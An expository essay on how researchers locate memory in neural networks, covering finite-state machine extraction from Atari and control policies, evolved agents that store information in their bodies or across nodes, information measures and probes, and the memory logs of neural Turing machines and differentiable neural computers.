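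The tests with known answers avoided this problem because they were partly random. In Blind, for example, the input number was random, so over many runs each state occurred with each kind of observation, which filled the table. The Atari games were deterministic, so the same actions always produced the same screens. Success on Blind and Amnesia is therefore weak evidence that the method can separate memory from vision in Pong.

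Koul and colleagues recorded Atari games in which, for part of the time, 30 per cent of the moves were random. Random moves put the ball in places where it wouldn't normally be at that moment, so these games could show whether the network responded to the ball's position or to the time elapsed. But the researchers describe using the recordings only to train the autoencoders.

### The original policy and the pruned one

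At least one of the Atari networks used the screen, although the pruning results might suggest otherwise. In the Pong machine with the kill shots, the state at the decision point is the same in odd and even rounds, but the next state differs. A machine's next state depends only on its current state and the observation, so the observation must have made the difference. The modified network was therefore using the ball's position to choose its actions, even though the choice had no effect on the score.

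Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. If the driver were forced to take the same route every time, the trips would take just as long. That would show that the driver didn't need the thermometer, but it wouldn't rule out that the driver had been reading it.

Because the same actions always produce the same screens in these games, anyone can record a network's actions and replay them as a fixed sequence for the same score. Danesh and colleagues accept this, but point out that it doesn't mean a network will learn a fixed sequence, and most of theirs had not. Pruning also shows that the machine could take a different branch and still do equally well, which replaying the actions wouldn't show.

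The difference between the Atari games and the control tasks is also partly one of predictability. CartPole starts each episode from a random position, so no fixed sequence of actions could balance the pole every time. The method struggled on Atari games with some randomness added, producing machines that consisted mostly of states that appeared in one episode and not in others. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their method may be inadequate for these games, or that the networks may have stored many separate action patterns and used whichever was nearest.

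In *A2*, Lu and Liu (2019) adapted the bottleneck method to a network that holds an underwater platform in place against forces stronger than its thrusters. They dealt with variation differently, by keeping only the states that occurred under many different patterns of disturbance. Such states are less likely to be just labels for moments in one recording. In about 70 per cent of the test episodes, the network cycled among some of these states, each of which corresponded to a thrust at its limit. Lu and Liu write that they still cannot fully understand the network.

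### Machines that depend on the observer

The basic objection to extracting machines from networks long predates these studies. Two states of a machine are the same only if they would produce the same outputs for all future inputs. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argues that extraction methods break this rule when they group states that are merely close together at one moment.

His example is a recurrent network with three units and no input, which outputs A when its first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started a thousand copies from points within 0.01 of one another. At first they all gave the same output, but from the seventh step on their outputs could differ, and after 50 steps the copies had spread across the network's whole range. If an observer treated the starting points as one state, that state would lead sometimes to A and sometimes to B, so the network would appear random even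 though it is deterministic. Dividing the space into smaller regions delays this problem but does not prevent it.

Kolen and Pollack (1993) go further in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, using the example of a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left, which gives sequences such as rrrlllrrrllll. In each turn, the number of l's is within one of the number of r's. To describe wheels of every speed this way, a machine would have to count any number of r's, which no finite-state machine can do. The description requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful.

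If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each turn has three runs of nearly equal length. Describing these runs takes an even more powerful kind of grammar, a context-sensitive one, although the wheel hasn't changed. Kolen and Pollack conclude that a physical system's computational complexity depends on how someone measures it as well as on the system itself. The number of states also depends on the measurement, since a rock that never changes to the naked eye has a vast number of states at the atomic level.

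The Atari studies support this, at least for the number of states. Danesh and colleagues got minimised Space Invaders machines with 30 or 11 states, depending on the size of the bottlenecks. Both machines scored 1,820, so neither state count measures how much the network remembers.

A recurrent network can work as a finite-state machine, with each state occupying a region of its activity, though Wiles, Blair and Bodén note in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that such networks can also learn languages no finite-state machine can process. Koul and colleagues' method provides some evidence about whether a given network works as a finite-state machine. Earlier researchers divided up recordings of a network's activity without changing the network itself, so small differences they overlooked could still grow inside it. Koul and colleagues insert a bottleneck that rounds those differences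 away at every step. If the network still behaves the same way without further training, it didn't depend on those differences in the situations it met, though it might in others.

### Whether a network has one explanation

Other kinds of explanation in interpretability research have a similar problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether the field's standards guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. Its experiments tested two strategies, and neither gave a unique answer. The first is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. Different parts could reproduce the same behaviour, and one part could have several interpretations. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for it in the activations. Several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

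This problem is harder than the one in the three-screen game, where an altered run would distinguish the two machines. The search for a candidate algorithm already includes making matching interventions on the algorithm and the network, as in the chip example. This approach is called causal abstraction.

Deciding whether an intervention on the network matches one on the algorithm requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. A successful match would then reveal nothing about the network, since a sufficiently powerful map could compute the algorithm itself.

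Most researchers limit the map to linear functions, which are too simple to compute much themselves. But a network may store information in a form that no linear map can find. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that did this when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The paper also reports that nobody had yet found a clear example in a large pretrained language model, so the limit may be reasonable there. Sutter and colleagues object that without the limit to linear functions, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

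This criticism applies less to the autoencoders in the Atari studies than to a map fitted to a chosen algorithm. The autoencoders are also non-linear, but Koul and colleagues trained them only to reproduce the network's own activations, not to match a particular machine. Most of the freedom to shape the machine came later, when they filled in its missing transitions.

### Choosing the inputs and checking the machine

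If blank cells cause the trouble, one solution is to choose the inputs instead of relying on recordings. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav did this in 2017 for networks that classify strings, using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a chosen string. In the three-screen game, the sequence A, A would be a membership query. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine agrees with the network on every string. If they disagree on a string, the method uses that string to build a better machine.

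This method deals with the problem of untested cases, but Koul and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply directly to networks that choose actions, and that it produces a separate approximation of the network. Inputs are also much harder to choose for Atari games than for strings of 0s and 1s, because an 80-by-80 image has more variations than anyone could try, and most would never appear in a game. An experimenter would have to decide which screens count as fair tests, and the result could depend on that decision.

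In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) insert a bottleneck into the network to extract a finite-state machine. They combine the machine with a mathematical model of the environment and use a program called a model checker to calculate the probability that the machine will meet a stated requirement. This avoids the question of whether the machine explains the network.

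In one of their simple examples, an agent must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9, but three of its possible positions look identical. A machine with one memory state that always goes up reaches the goal only a third of the time. With two memory states, it can alternate between up and down and meet the requirement. When a machine fails the check, the model checker identifies the situations responsible, and the researchers either allow more memory or train the network further. In a navigation task with about 160,000 states, they obtained a machine with nine memory states that had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle.

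Kolen had allowed for this kind of use. If a designer uses the network only to design a machine and then discards the network, the machine doesn't have to describe it correctly. Because the machine may not do so, a result like 0.98 applies to the extracted machine and doesn't carry over to the original network. The result also holds only as far as the model of the environment is accurate. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a formal proof is always about a model, and that someone still has to show that the real system matches it.

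## Evolved agents whose memory is spread over neurons, body and surroundings

Extracting a finite-state machine from a network assumes that the agent's memory is in the network. That may be wrong for an agent that moves, because it can also store information in its position. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer and his colleagues study this possibility with simulated agents that have only a few neurons. They also simulate each agent's body and surroundings, so they have equations for everything that could hold a memory.

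A genetic algorithm starts with random networks, scores each one on a task, and copies the better ones with small random changes, repeating this over many generations. Nobody designs how these agents remember, so researchers then have to work out how the most successful ones do it.

### Catching the smaller object

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses an early agent of this kind, which caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds. *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, also by Beer, describes a task from his work with Paul Williams that depends more clearly on memory. The agent sees two objects fall, one after the other. It must catch the second if it is smaller than the first, and avoid it otherwise. The first object is gone by the time the agent has to choose, so something must still carry a trace of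 its size.

The agents run on continuous-time recurrent neural networks, in which each neuron's state changes smoothly according to this equation:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ(t)

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ is a constant bias, and Iᵢ(t) is the input from the sensors. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The time constant τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron changes.

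A neuron like this can hold a trace of the past by changing slowly or through feedback. With no input and no connections, its state fades as y(0)e^(−t/τ), so after 10 time units a neuron with τ = 75 still has 88 per cent of its starting value, while a neuron with τ = 1 has almost nothing left. A slow neuron can therefore hold a graded quantity, such as a size, for a while. A neuron that excites itself with a weight of 10 and has a bias of −5 holds one of two values. Without input, it settles at 0.07 if it starts below 5 and at 9.93 if it starts above 5. A brief input that pushes it above 5 will leave it near 9.93 after the input has ended, and it will stay there until something disturbs it.

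The two resting values are attractors, states that the system moves towards when its input is constant. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

Beer and Williams analysed the size-comparing agents in two ways. One was an information analysis, in which they calculated, at each moment, the mutual information between each neuron's state and the size of the first object. This requires many trials, because a neuron's value on a single trial doesn't show how it would have differed for another size. If there were eight equally likely sizes and the neuron had a different value for each, it would carry three bits of information about size. The analysis showed how this information moved through the network as the first object fell, and which neurons still carried it at the end.

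Beer and Williams used dynamical analysis to study how the network reaches its choice. The sensor input changes constantly, partly because the agent moves, so they froze the input at its value for one moment and worked out where the network would settle. They repeated this for later moments. Early in the second object's fall there was only one attractor, and the network headed towards it on every trial. Later there was a bifurcation, a change in the set of attractors, which left two: one associated with catching and the other with avoiding. The network's state at that point, which still depends on the first object, determines which attractor's basin it is in.

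The information and dynamical analyses are consistent. One neuron carried the most information about the objects' relative size when the paths for catching and avoiding were furthest apart. On its own, the information analysis shows only that an observer could decode the sizes. The dynamical analysis comes closer to an explanation because it shows how a small difference left by the first object can grow into a different action.

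### Memory in the agent's position

Beer reports that evolution produced both "largely disembodied" and "strongly embodied" strategies for this task. An agent with an embodied strategy can store the first object's size in its own position, as illustrated by an invented agent simpler than any of Beer's.

The two objects are never the same width. Both fall along the same vertical line, and the agent starts directly below. When the first object appears, the agent moves right until the object is no longer overhead, then stops, having moved half the object's width. When the second object appears, the agent checks whether anything is overhead. If so, the second object is wider than the first, and the agent moves away. If not, the second object is narrower, and the agent goes back to catch it. The network has to track which object it is dealing with, but it doesn't have to record either object's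 size.

Suppose the first object is 2, 4, 6 or 8 units wide with equal probability. Between the two objects, the agent is 1, 2, 3 or 4 units from the centre, so its position carries the full two bits of information about the width. Its neurons have returned to the same state in every case, so they carry zero bits. Anyone who examines only the neurons will conclude that the agent has forgotten the first object.

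The information then seems to return when the second object appears. If that object is always 5 units wide, it covers the agent when the first was 2 or 4 units wide and misses it when the first was 6 or 8. As soon as the second object appears, the overhead sensor therefore carries one bit about the width of the first, which is now gone, and a probe on the network could read that bit. An observer who recorded only the neurons might guess that the network had stored the information undetected in the meantime.

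An intervention can show where the agent's memory is stored. If an experimenter resets the neurons between the first and second objects without disturbing the count of objects, the agent's behaviour does not change. If the experimenter instead pushes the agent from 1 unit to 4 units from the centre, it will treat the second object as if the first had been 8 units wide. It will then try to catch a second object 5 units wide, which it should avoid. The agent therefore uses the information stored in its position.

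Déletang and colleagues used this kind of test in their 2021 report *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. In their floor-memory experiment, an agent walks down a corridor to a T-junction and must turn left or right according to the type of floor it saw at the start. It can keep the cue in its recurrent state, or it can walk along the left or right wall and turn according to which wall it is following. Both kinds of agent turn correctly, so their success doesn't show which one has the internal memory. The researchers pushed the agent to the opposite wall partway down the corridor. An agent with internal memory still turns correctly after the push, but an agent that relies on the wall turns the wrong way.

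The push can put the agent in a situation it never met in training, and an agent with internal memory might then fail simply because the situation is unfamiliar. A consistent switch to the opposite turn is therefore much better evidence of external memory than a general drop in accuracy.

### Learning without changing a weight

In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (2007), Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved neural circuits that learn while every weight stays the same, although people usually think of learning in a neural network as a change in its weights.

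The task is based on experiments with the sea slug *Aplysia*. There are two foods with different smells. In environment A only the first food is edible, and in environment B only the second is. On each trial, the agent smells one of the foods, then opens its mouth or keeps it closed. After a delay, it receives a positive or negative signal depending on whether it did the right thing. The environment can switch between trials without warning, so a mistake just after a switch is unavoidable.

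An agent that ignores the smell or the signal can get only half the trials right on random sequences. To do better, it has to combine the smell, its action and the outcome. If it eats the first food and gets a negative signal, it should refuse that food next time and also accept the other food, even though it hasn't tried that one since the switch.

Eight of ten evolutionary searches with three-neuron circuits succeeded. The best circuit scored 99.97 per cent on a test of all possible ten-trial sequences of smells, each with one switch. It also passed tests on some sequences of up to 50 trials.

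In this circuit, neuron 1 controls the mouth. The output of neuron 3 is nearly identical to that of neuron 1 in environment B, and nearly its mirror image in environment A. The weights are fixed, so the connection between the two neurons can't change sign when the environment changes, even though the recordings make it look as if it does.

The answer is in the attractors. Without any input, the circuit has two of them, one on the left of the researchers' diagram and one on the right. Phattanasri and colleagues follow the circuit through three trials with the same smell:

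1. In environment A, the circuit starts in the right-hand basin. The smell leads to an open mouth, which is correct, and the positive signal leaves the circuit in the same basin.
2. The environment switches to B. The smell opens the mouth again, which is now wrong. The negative signal pushes the circuit's state into the left-hand basin.
3. The smell arrives again. The circuit now starts from a different place, follows a different path, and keeps its mouth closed.

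The circuit has learned which environment it is in, and it stores this one bit in its recurrent state, the three numbers y₁, y₂ and y₃. The weights determine where the basins are and how each signal moves the state between them. The weights hold the ability to learn that evolution produced, but they are identical before and after the switch.

A list of attractors wouldn't fully explain the circuit, because it often doesn't reach one before the next input arrives. Phattanasri and colleagues also extracted a finite-state machine from the circuit, but they stress that it only summarises normal operation and doesn't show how the circuit would respond to larger disturbances.

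In a second set of experiments, the weights could change during the agent's life. The rule strengthened a connection when the two neurons had similar activity and weakened it when they didn't. Searches then succeeded less often. All those with four or five neurons failed, and only two of fifteen with six neurons succeeded. In the best of these circuits, the weights worked like additional neurons. They changed about as quickly as the neurons did, which is too fast to gather information over a whole trial. When the researchers forced the weights to change more slowly, no circuit fully succeeded. The best one could adapt to a switch in one direction, but not to a switch back.

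The searches were too few to show that fixed weights are better for this task. But the fast-changing weights show that an observer can't infer how long a memory lasts from the kind of component that holds it. Weights usually hold long-term information, but in this circuit they were part of the short-term memory.

Slower changes can also be difficult to find because they can be spread over many connections. Phattanasri and colleagues cite a 1993 model of a leech's bending reflex. When researchers retrained the model to respond more weakly or more strongly, every weight changed very slightly, so no single connection would have stood out to someone looking for the change.

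### Information beyond the sensors

If a memory can be anywhere in the agent, it would be useful to have a measure that doesn't depend on knowing where to look. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, propose one, which they call R. It is the information that the agent's internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors supply:

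R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S)

E stands for the environment, M for the agent's internal states and S for its sensors. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term, H(E|S), is how uncertain an observer is about the environment after reading the sensors. The second is how uncertain the observer is after reading the internal states as well.

The two-cell agent from the first section shows why the sensors matter. While the light is on, the sensors carry its colour, so H(E|S) is zero and R is zero, even if the cells contain a perfect copy. After the light goes out, the sensors carry no information about its colour. H(E|S) is one bit and H(E|M,S) is zero, so R is one bit. A digital camera has an R of zero because its internal state contains nothing beyond its current input.

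Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on agents that catch small blocks and avoid large ones. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally across a 20-by-20 grid while the agent moves along the bottom row. The agent has four upward-facing sensors with a blind spot in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor patterns reveal the block's size, so the agent has to compare what it senses at two or more moments.

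The researchers evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, ten hidden nodes and two motor nodes. One was an artificial neural network, which computes weighted sums. The other was a Markov Brain, whose nodes are all either 0 or 1 and influence one another through logic gates. They ran evolution 200 times for each kind, with 10,000 generations per run. Eighteen of the Markov Brains made the right choice in all 80 test situations, while the best neural networks did so in 77.

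On average, R increased over the generations in both kinds of network, and more so in the Markov Brains. The paper suggests that R should predict how successful an agent is. At the end of the runs it did in the Markov Brains, where its correlation with success was 0.55. In the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which could easily be chance.

Even a strong correlation across runs wouldn't show that a particular agent uses the information R measures. Better evidence comes from how the agents control their movements. As the Markov Brains evolved, their sensors became less useful for predicting their motor actions one step later, so the internal states must have had more influence. Sensor nodes can't store anything, so even a delayed reaction has to pass through the internal states.

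R can also show how far back the memory goes. The internal states carried more information about the environment one step earlier than about the present, and still more about two steps earlier, but the amount fell at three steps. This fits the task, because the agent needs at least two steps to tell which way the block is moving and then has to act quickly.

The measure is limited for embodied agents because M covers only the states the observer chooses to include. If M contained only neurons, R would be zero between the two objects for the invented agent that keeps an object's size in its position. The researchers also had to choose which features of the environment to look for, such as the block's size and direction, and they acknowledge that this choice reflects their own view of what matters.

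### Eight rules that nobody understands

The gates in these Markov Brains always give the same output for the same input, so Marstaller and colleagues could write out one of the perfect networks as eight logical rules. One rule is easy to understand:

node 6 at t+1 = (NOT node 4) AND (node 0 OR node 6), all at t

Nodes 0, 4 and 6 form a one-bit memory of a kind found in electronics textbooks. Node 0 is a sensor. If it detects the block while node 4 is off, node 6 switches on. Node 6 then keeps itself on, even if the sensor no longer detects anything, until node 4 resets it.

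The rules become hard to follow at node 4, which depends on nodes 2, 5 and 6. Node 5 depends on nodes 2, 10, 12 and 14, and the rule for node 10 lists five separate combinations that switch it on. The rules predict every step the network will take, but the paper calls such designs "epistemically opaque", meaning that people don't understand them at a basic level. As with the simulated processor, researchers can see the whole network but have no explanation of how it works.

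When the researchers calculated R for single nodes, they found that some mostly represented one feature of the environment, while others represented several. They describe representations as generally "smeared" over several nodes. Adding up the values for single nodes is therefore risky, because two nodes can carry more information together than the sum of what each carries alone.

### A bit split between two nodes

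In the extreme case, no single node carries any information about what the agent remembers. Suppose an agent has to remember a bit X, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. One node stores a random key bit K, and another stores X XOR K, which is 0 if X and K are the same and 1 if they differ.

| X | K | First node: X XOR K | Second node: K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
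| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whether the first node is 0 or 1, X is 0 in one row and 1 in another. Each combination of X and the first node has probability ¼, which equals ½ × ½, so the two are independent and the first node carries 0 bits about X. The second node contains only the key, so it also carries 0 bits about X.

The two nodes together determine X. Each of the four rows contributes ¼ × log₂(¼ ÷ (½ × ¼)), or a quarter of a bit, for a total of one bit. An observer who checks one node at a time will find no information about X, however many trials there are.

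A probe given both nodes may still fail if it is linear. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of their values with a threshold, and no choice of weights gets more than three of the four rows right. The probe has to be able to combine the nodes non-linearly.

Ablation can identify both nodes, although a probe on either one finds nothing. Suppose the agent acts on X by taking the XOR of the two nodes, which recovers the original bit. Zeroing the first node leaves only the key, so the agent is right half the time, and zeroing the second has the same effect. The image networks in the first section might have contained something similar, since patching changed the count but probes recovered little about it.

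Patching one node at a time is harder to interpret. If an experimenter copies the first node from a trial where X is 1 into a trial where X is 0, the agent acts as if X were 1 only when the two trials have the same key. On average, this patch works half the time, while copying both nodes works every time.

Transfer entropy can miss the connection as well. This measure is similar to the Granger causality that Jonas and Kording tried on the processor, but it gives its answer in bits and doesn't assume that relationships are linear. It measures how much the present state of one node, A, helps predict the next state of another, Y, once the present state of Y is known:

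T(A→Y) = I(Y(t+1); A(t) | Y(t))

If node Y takes the XOR of the two memory nodes, and X and K are new random bits at every step, then the transfer entropy from each memory node to Y is zero, even though both are direct causes of Y. Conditioning on the other memory node raises each transfer entropy to one bit.

Timing can also cause transfer entropy to miss connections. *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (Candadai, 2021) describes a test on a simulated network with known wiring. Transfer entropy detected 36 per cent of the true connections when researchers allowed for a delay of only one time step, and up to 73 per cent when they allowed for several delays.

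Researchers can look for a bit split across several nodes by examining groups of nodes, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of nodes. The ten hidden nodes in a Markov Brain form 1,023 groups, and the 32 recurrent units in the Atari networks form more than four billion. Some of the pieces may also be outside the network. If the first node held X XOR K and the agent's position held K, a search of every group of neurons would find zero bits of information about X.

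### Smearing and robustness

Spreading information over more nodes protects it if each node holds a copy, as in the version of the two-cell agent in which both cells feed the action. Losing one copy then does no harm. In the XOR case, the information is also spread over two nodes, but an error in just one of them reverses the answer. If each node independently has a 10 per cent chance of flipping, the agent recovers the wrong bit 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it had stored X in a single node.

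Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The Structure of Evolved Representations across Different Substrates for Artificial Intelligence*, later compared trained and evolved agents that used Markov Brains, simple recurrent networks or LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep and discard. The Markov Brains concentrated information about the environment in a few nodes. The other two kinds of network smeared it across all their nodes, which the paper links to their greater vulnerability to noise.

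The comparison doesn't prove that smearing caused the vulnerability, because the networks also differ in other ways. A Markov Brain's nodes can only be 0 or 1, for instance, so a small disturbance may disappear when the node takes its next value. Predicting how robust a memory is requires knowing how many nodes hold it and whether they hold copies or fragments.

### Do these agents store representations?

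Researchers have long disputed whether agents like these represent anything. In a second talk, *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer asks under what conditions we would want to say that an internal state represents something.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model of the world. He built robots in layers that connected perception directly to action. Wheeler, in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, describes thinking as the changing state of a dynamical system and rejects the view that it consists of computing with representations. He thinks the best reason to describe it this way comes from agents embedded in their surroundings. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that Beer's models can reveal misconceptions about behaviours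 that people had expected to involve internal representations.

Marstaller and colleagues reply that Brooks's approach works only for problems that can be solved without past information or other knowledge of the context, and that progress with it has stalled. They think evolution will produce representations whenever a task is complicated enough to need them.

The learning circuit is a good test case because its state carries information about the type of environment, which its sensors don't supply between trials, and because that state can be wrong. Just after a switch from A to B, the circuit is still in the basin for A and eats the wrong food. Marstaller and colleagues, following the philosopher John Haugeland, treat the possibility of error as one of the marks of representation, and a simple imprint on a sensor lacks that possibility.

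A sceptic can object that the circuit never uses its state to determine where it is. It just follows different paths from different starting points, as a marble does in a tray with two hollows. The marble's position also carries information about which way someone last tilted the tray, but few people would say that it represents the tilt. A defender of representation can reply that evolution selected the circuit's two basins because they lead to the right food in each environment, whereas nothing selected the hollows for what they indicate about the tilt.

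The two sides mainly disagree about whether that history is enough. A more detailed recording of the circuit wouldn't resolve this, because both sides can accept the same equations and the same predictions about what happens when someone moves the state into the other basin. Beer takes a similar view of the related argument between information-processing and dynamical accounts. He treats information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical ways to analyze the same system, and thinks the useful question is how their explanations are connected.

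The disagreement matters more in practice when the memory is outside the network. The agent that stores the first object's size in its own position depends on that stored trace while it waits, and anyone who wanted to erase the memory would have to move the agent. Marstaller and colleagues limit representations to internal states, so by their definition the agent has no representation of the size during the wait. Someone who agrees with Brooks could call this a success for intelligence without representation.

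## Networks with a separate memory that can be displayed

A simulated agent's position can end up serving as a memory without anyone planning it. Engineers can also deliberately give a network a separate memory, in the form of a table of slots, and log every read and write. The log shows which slot the network used, but not what the slot contained or what the network did with the contents.

### A controller and a table of numbers

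*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) described the best-known early design of this kind. The name comes from the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes on an endless tape. A neural Turing machine has a neural network, called the controller, and a memory matrix, a table of numbers in which each row is one slot. At each step, the controller directs one or more read heads and write heads.

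An ordinary computer reads one address at a time. These heads read every row at once in different proportions, so that small changes to the controller produce small changes in the result, which training by gradient descent requires. If M(i) is row i and w(i) is its share of the read, the head returns

r = Σ w(i) M(i)

The shares, called weightings, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. One way to set them is content-based addressing, in which the controller produces a key k and the head favours rows that resemble it:

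w(i) = exp(β K[k, M(i)]) / Σⱼ exp(β K[k, M(j)])

K is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The key strength β controls how sharply the head focuses. Here is one read from a memory with three rows, using the key (1, 0):

| Row | Contents | Similarity to key | Weighting, β = 5 | Weighting, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
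| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.982 | 0.606 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.018 | 0.272 |
| 3 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 0.0003 | 0.122 |

With β = 5, the head returns (0.79, 0.61), which is nearly row 1. The key's second entry was zero, so the head has recovered a value that the key didn't contain. With β = 1, it returns (0.39, 0.71), a mixture that doesn't match any row.

A write first erases and then adds:

M(i) ← M(i) × (1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

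The controller supplies the erase vector e, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and the add vector a. The multiplication is entry by entry. A head focused entirely on row 1, with e = (1, 1) and a = (0, 1), replaces that row with (0, 1).

Heads can also use location-based addressing, which takes the weighting from the previous step and shifts it, for example by one row. This lets a head move through the memory in order, whatever the rows contain.

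### What the access plots showed

An access plot shows time along one axis and memory rows along the other, and its shading shows the weighting on each row. Graves and colleagues made these plots for several small tasks. In the simplest, the network received a sequence of up to 20 random eight-bit vectors and then had to reproduce it.

At each step, the write head focused on one row, wrote a vector there and moved to the next row. The read head then went through the same rows in the same order, and the vectors it read matched the ones the network had written. The researchers summarised this procedure as a short program.

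If the network runs this program, it should still copy sequences longer than any in training, as long as the memory has enough rows. The network copied sequences of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes, while an LSTM without a separate memory got rapidly worse beyond 20. At 120 vectors, the network repeated one vector and so produced all the later ones a step late, which is the error you would expect if the read head had failed to advance once. The LSTM's failure suggests that the longer copies depended on the memory matrix, since recurrent state alone couldn't hold them.

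In another task, the network received several items, each made of three six-bit vectors, with a marker between items. It then received one item again and had to output the item that had followed it. The read plot showed the head jumping straight to the right place, but not how it found that place. The write plot showed that at each marker, the network had written an extra vector, a compressed version of the item it had just received. When the query arrived, the network computed the same compressed version, found the matching row by content, and moved on one row to where the next item began.

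The contents of that extra row match none of the inputs, so they would mean little on their own. Their purpose becomes clear from when the network wrote them and which key it later used to find them.

A sorting task showed that the choice of row can also carry information. The network had to output vectors in order of their assigned priorities. The researchers suspected that each vector's priority determined where the network wrote it, so they fitted a linear function from priority to row. Its predictions closely matched the actual write locations. The read head then went through the rows in order, so copying out the rows in a different order would preserve the vectors but lose the sorting.

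The plots could even explain individual mistakes. When the network was predicting the next bit in a sequence, it seemed to keep a tally for each five-bit pattern in a separate location. At one wrong prediction, the head appeared to have gone to the tally for 01111 when the last five bits were 01101.

### The London Underground in memory

The neural Turing machine couldn't free rows for reuse, and it lost track of the order of its writes whenever the write head jumped. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, fixed both problems in the differentiable neural computer. It records how heavily each row is in use, and keeps a table of links L, in which L[i, j] is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i straight after row j. Each read head mixes three weightings:

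w = π₁b + π₂c + π₃f

Here c comes from content lookup, while b and f follow the links backwards and forwards from the last row read. The proportions π₁, π₂ and π₃ add up to 1. Logging them shows how the head found a row as well as which row it found.

The researchers trained the network on random graphs and then gave it part of the London Underground map as a list of connections, each consisting of a station, a neighbouring station and a line. The example they plotted had 18 connections among seven stations. The network wrote each connection to a separate row, followed by seven instructions that began at Victoria and specified which line to take at each step.

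Using logistic regression as a simple probe, the researchers could recover the connection stored in each row. This let them interpret the reads. One head followed the links forwards and fetched the instructions in order, while the other used content lookup to find the stations. At the last step, the probe decoded the second head's key as a connection from Oxford Circus, eastbound on the Central line, with no destination. The row that the head found with this key held the complete connection, which ended at Tottenham Court Road.

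On a larger map of central London, the network got 98.8 per cent of seven-step journeys right, but only 55.3 per cent of four-step shortest-path problems.

The researchers also trained an agent to rearrange numbered blocks. It received several goals, such as "block 6 below block 2", and only afterwards learned which one to carry out. Just after the agent wrote a goal to memory, a probe on the memory could predict with 89 per cent accuracy the first move the agent would later make for that goal. Guessing from how often the agent made each move was right 17 per cent of the time.

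Graves and colleagues conclude that the agent had written its decision to memory before acting on it. The probe shows that the move could be decoded, but it was compared with move frequencies, which are an easy baseline to beat. The goal and starting board together limit which first moves make sense, so the memory might have held that information and not the decision itself. A probe trained only on the goal and the board would have been a harder baseline. Showing that the agent used a stored move would require intervening on the memory.

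### Contents that depend on the controller

The rows of these memories hold learned vectors, and the numbers in them have no fixed meaning. Suppose we reverse the sign of the second number in every row of the three-row memory, so that row 1 becomes (0.8, −0.6). We also reverse its sign in every key and add vector, and reverse the signs of the controller weights that receive it. All the similarities stay the same, the controller gets the same information, and the network behaves exactly as before. Two networks could therefore store the same fact as different numbers, and a probe fitted to one could fail on the other.

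The controller may also get the answer from somewhere else. The output of the differentiable neural computer is

y = υ + Wr

where r contains everything the heads have just read, W is a set of learned weights, and υ is the controller's own output. The controller is a recurrent network, so υ can draw on information in its recurrent state. If υ already contains the answer, the network can be right even when the heads read nothing useful, and an access plot could look just as orderly.

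In the 2014 paper, Graves and colleagues compare this recurrent state to the registers in a processor and the memory matrix to RAM. They note that a controller without recurrent state often makes the network easier to understand, because it has to keep its information in the matrix. But with one read head, such a controller can work on only one stored vector at a time, and the best results on the sorting task required eight read and write heads.

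Even with that simpler controller, the network stores some information outside the matrix. In the copying task, it used the head's previous weighting to locate the next row, so the head's position also served as memory, much like the position of the agent that had to catch the smaller object. The differentiable neural computer also stores the links and the record of which rows are in use. An observer who saved only the matrix would miss all of these.

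Wayne and Graves (2016) write in *Differentiable neural computers* that "the contents of memory and their use can be separated". Their example is that someone can use the same memory of the Underground to plan a route or to name the next station on a line. This separation makes the network's memory flexible, but also means that its contents don't determine what the network will do with them.

### What replaced these designs

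Both designs are now mainly of historical interest. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, explains that neural Turing machines are hard to train because unrolling them over all their time steps produces a very deep network. They also don't scale, because they access the complete memory. The differentiable neural computer used at most 512 memory rows in its published experiments, and its designers expected real problems to need thousands or millions.

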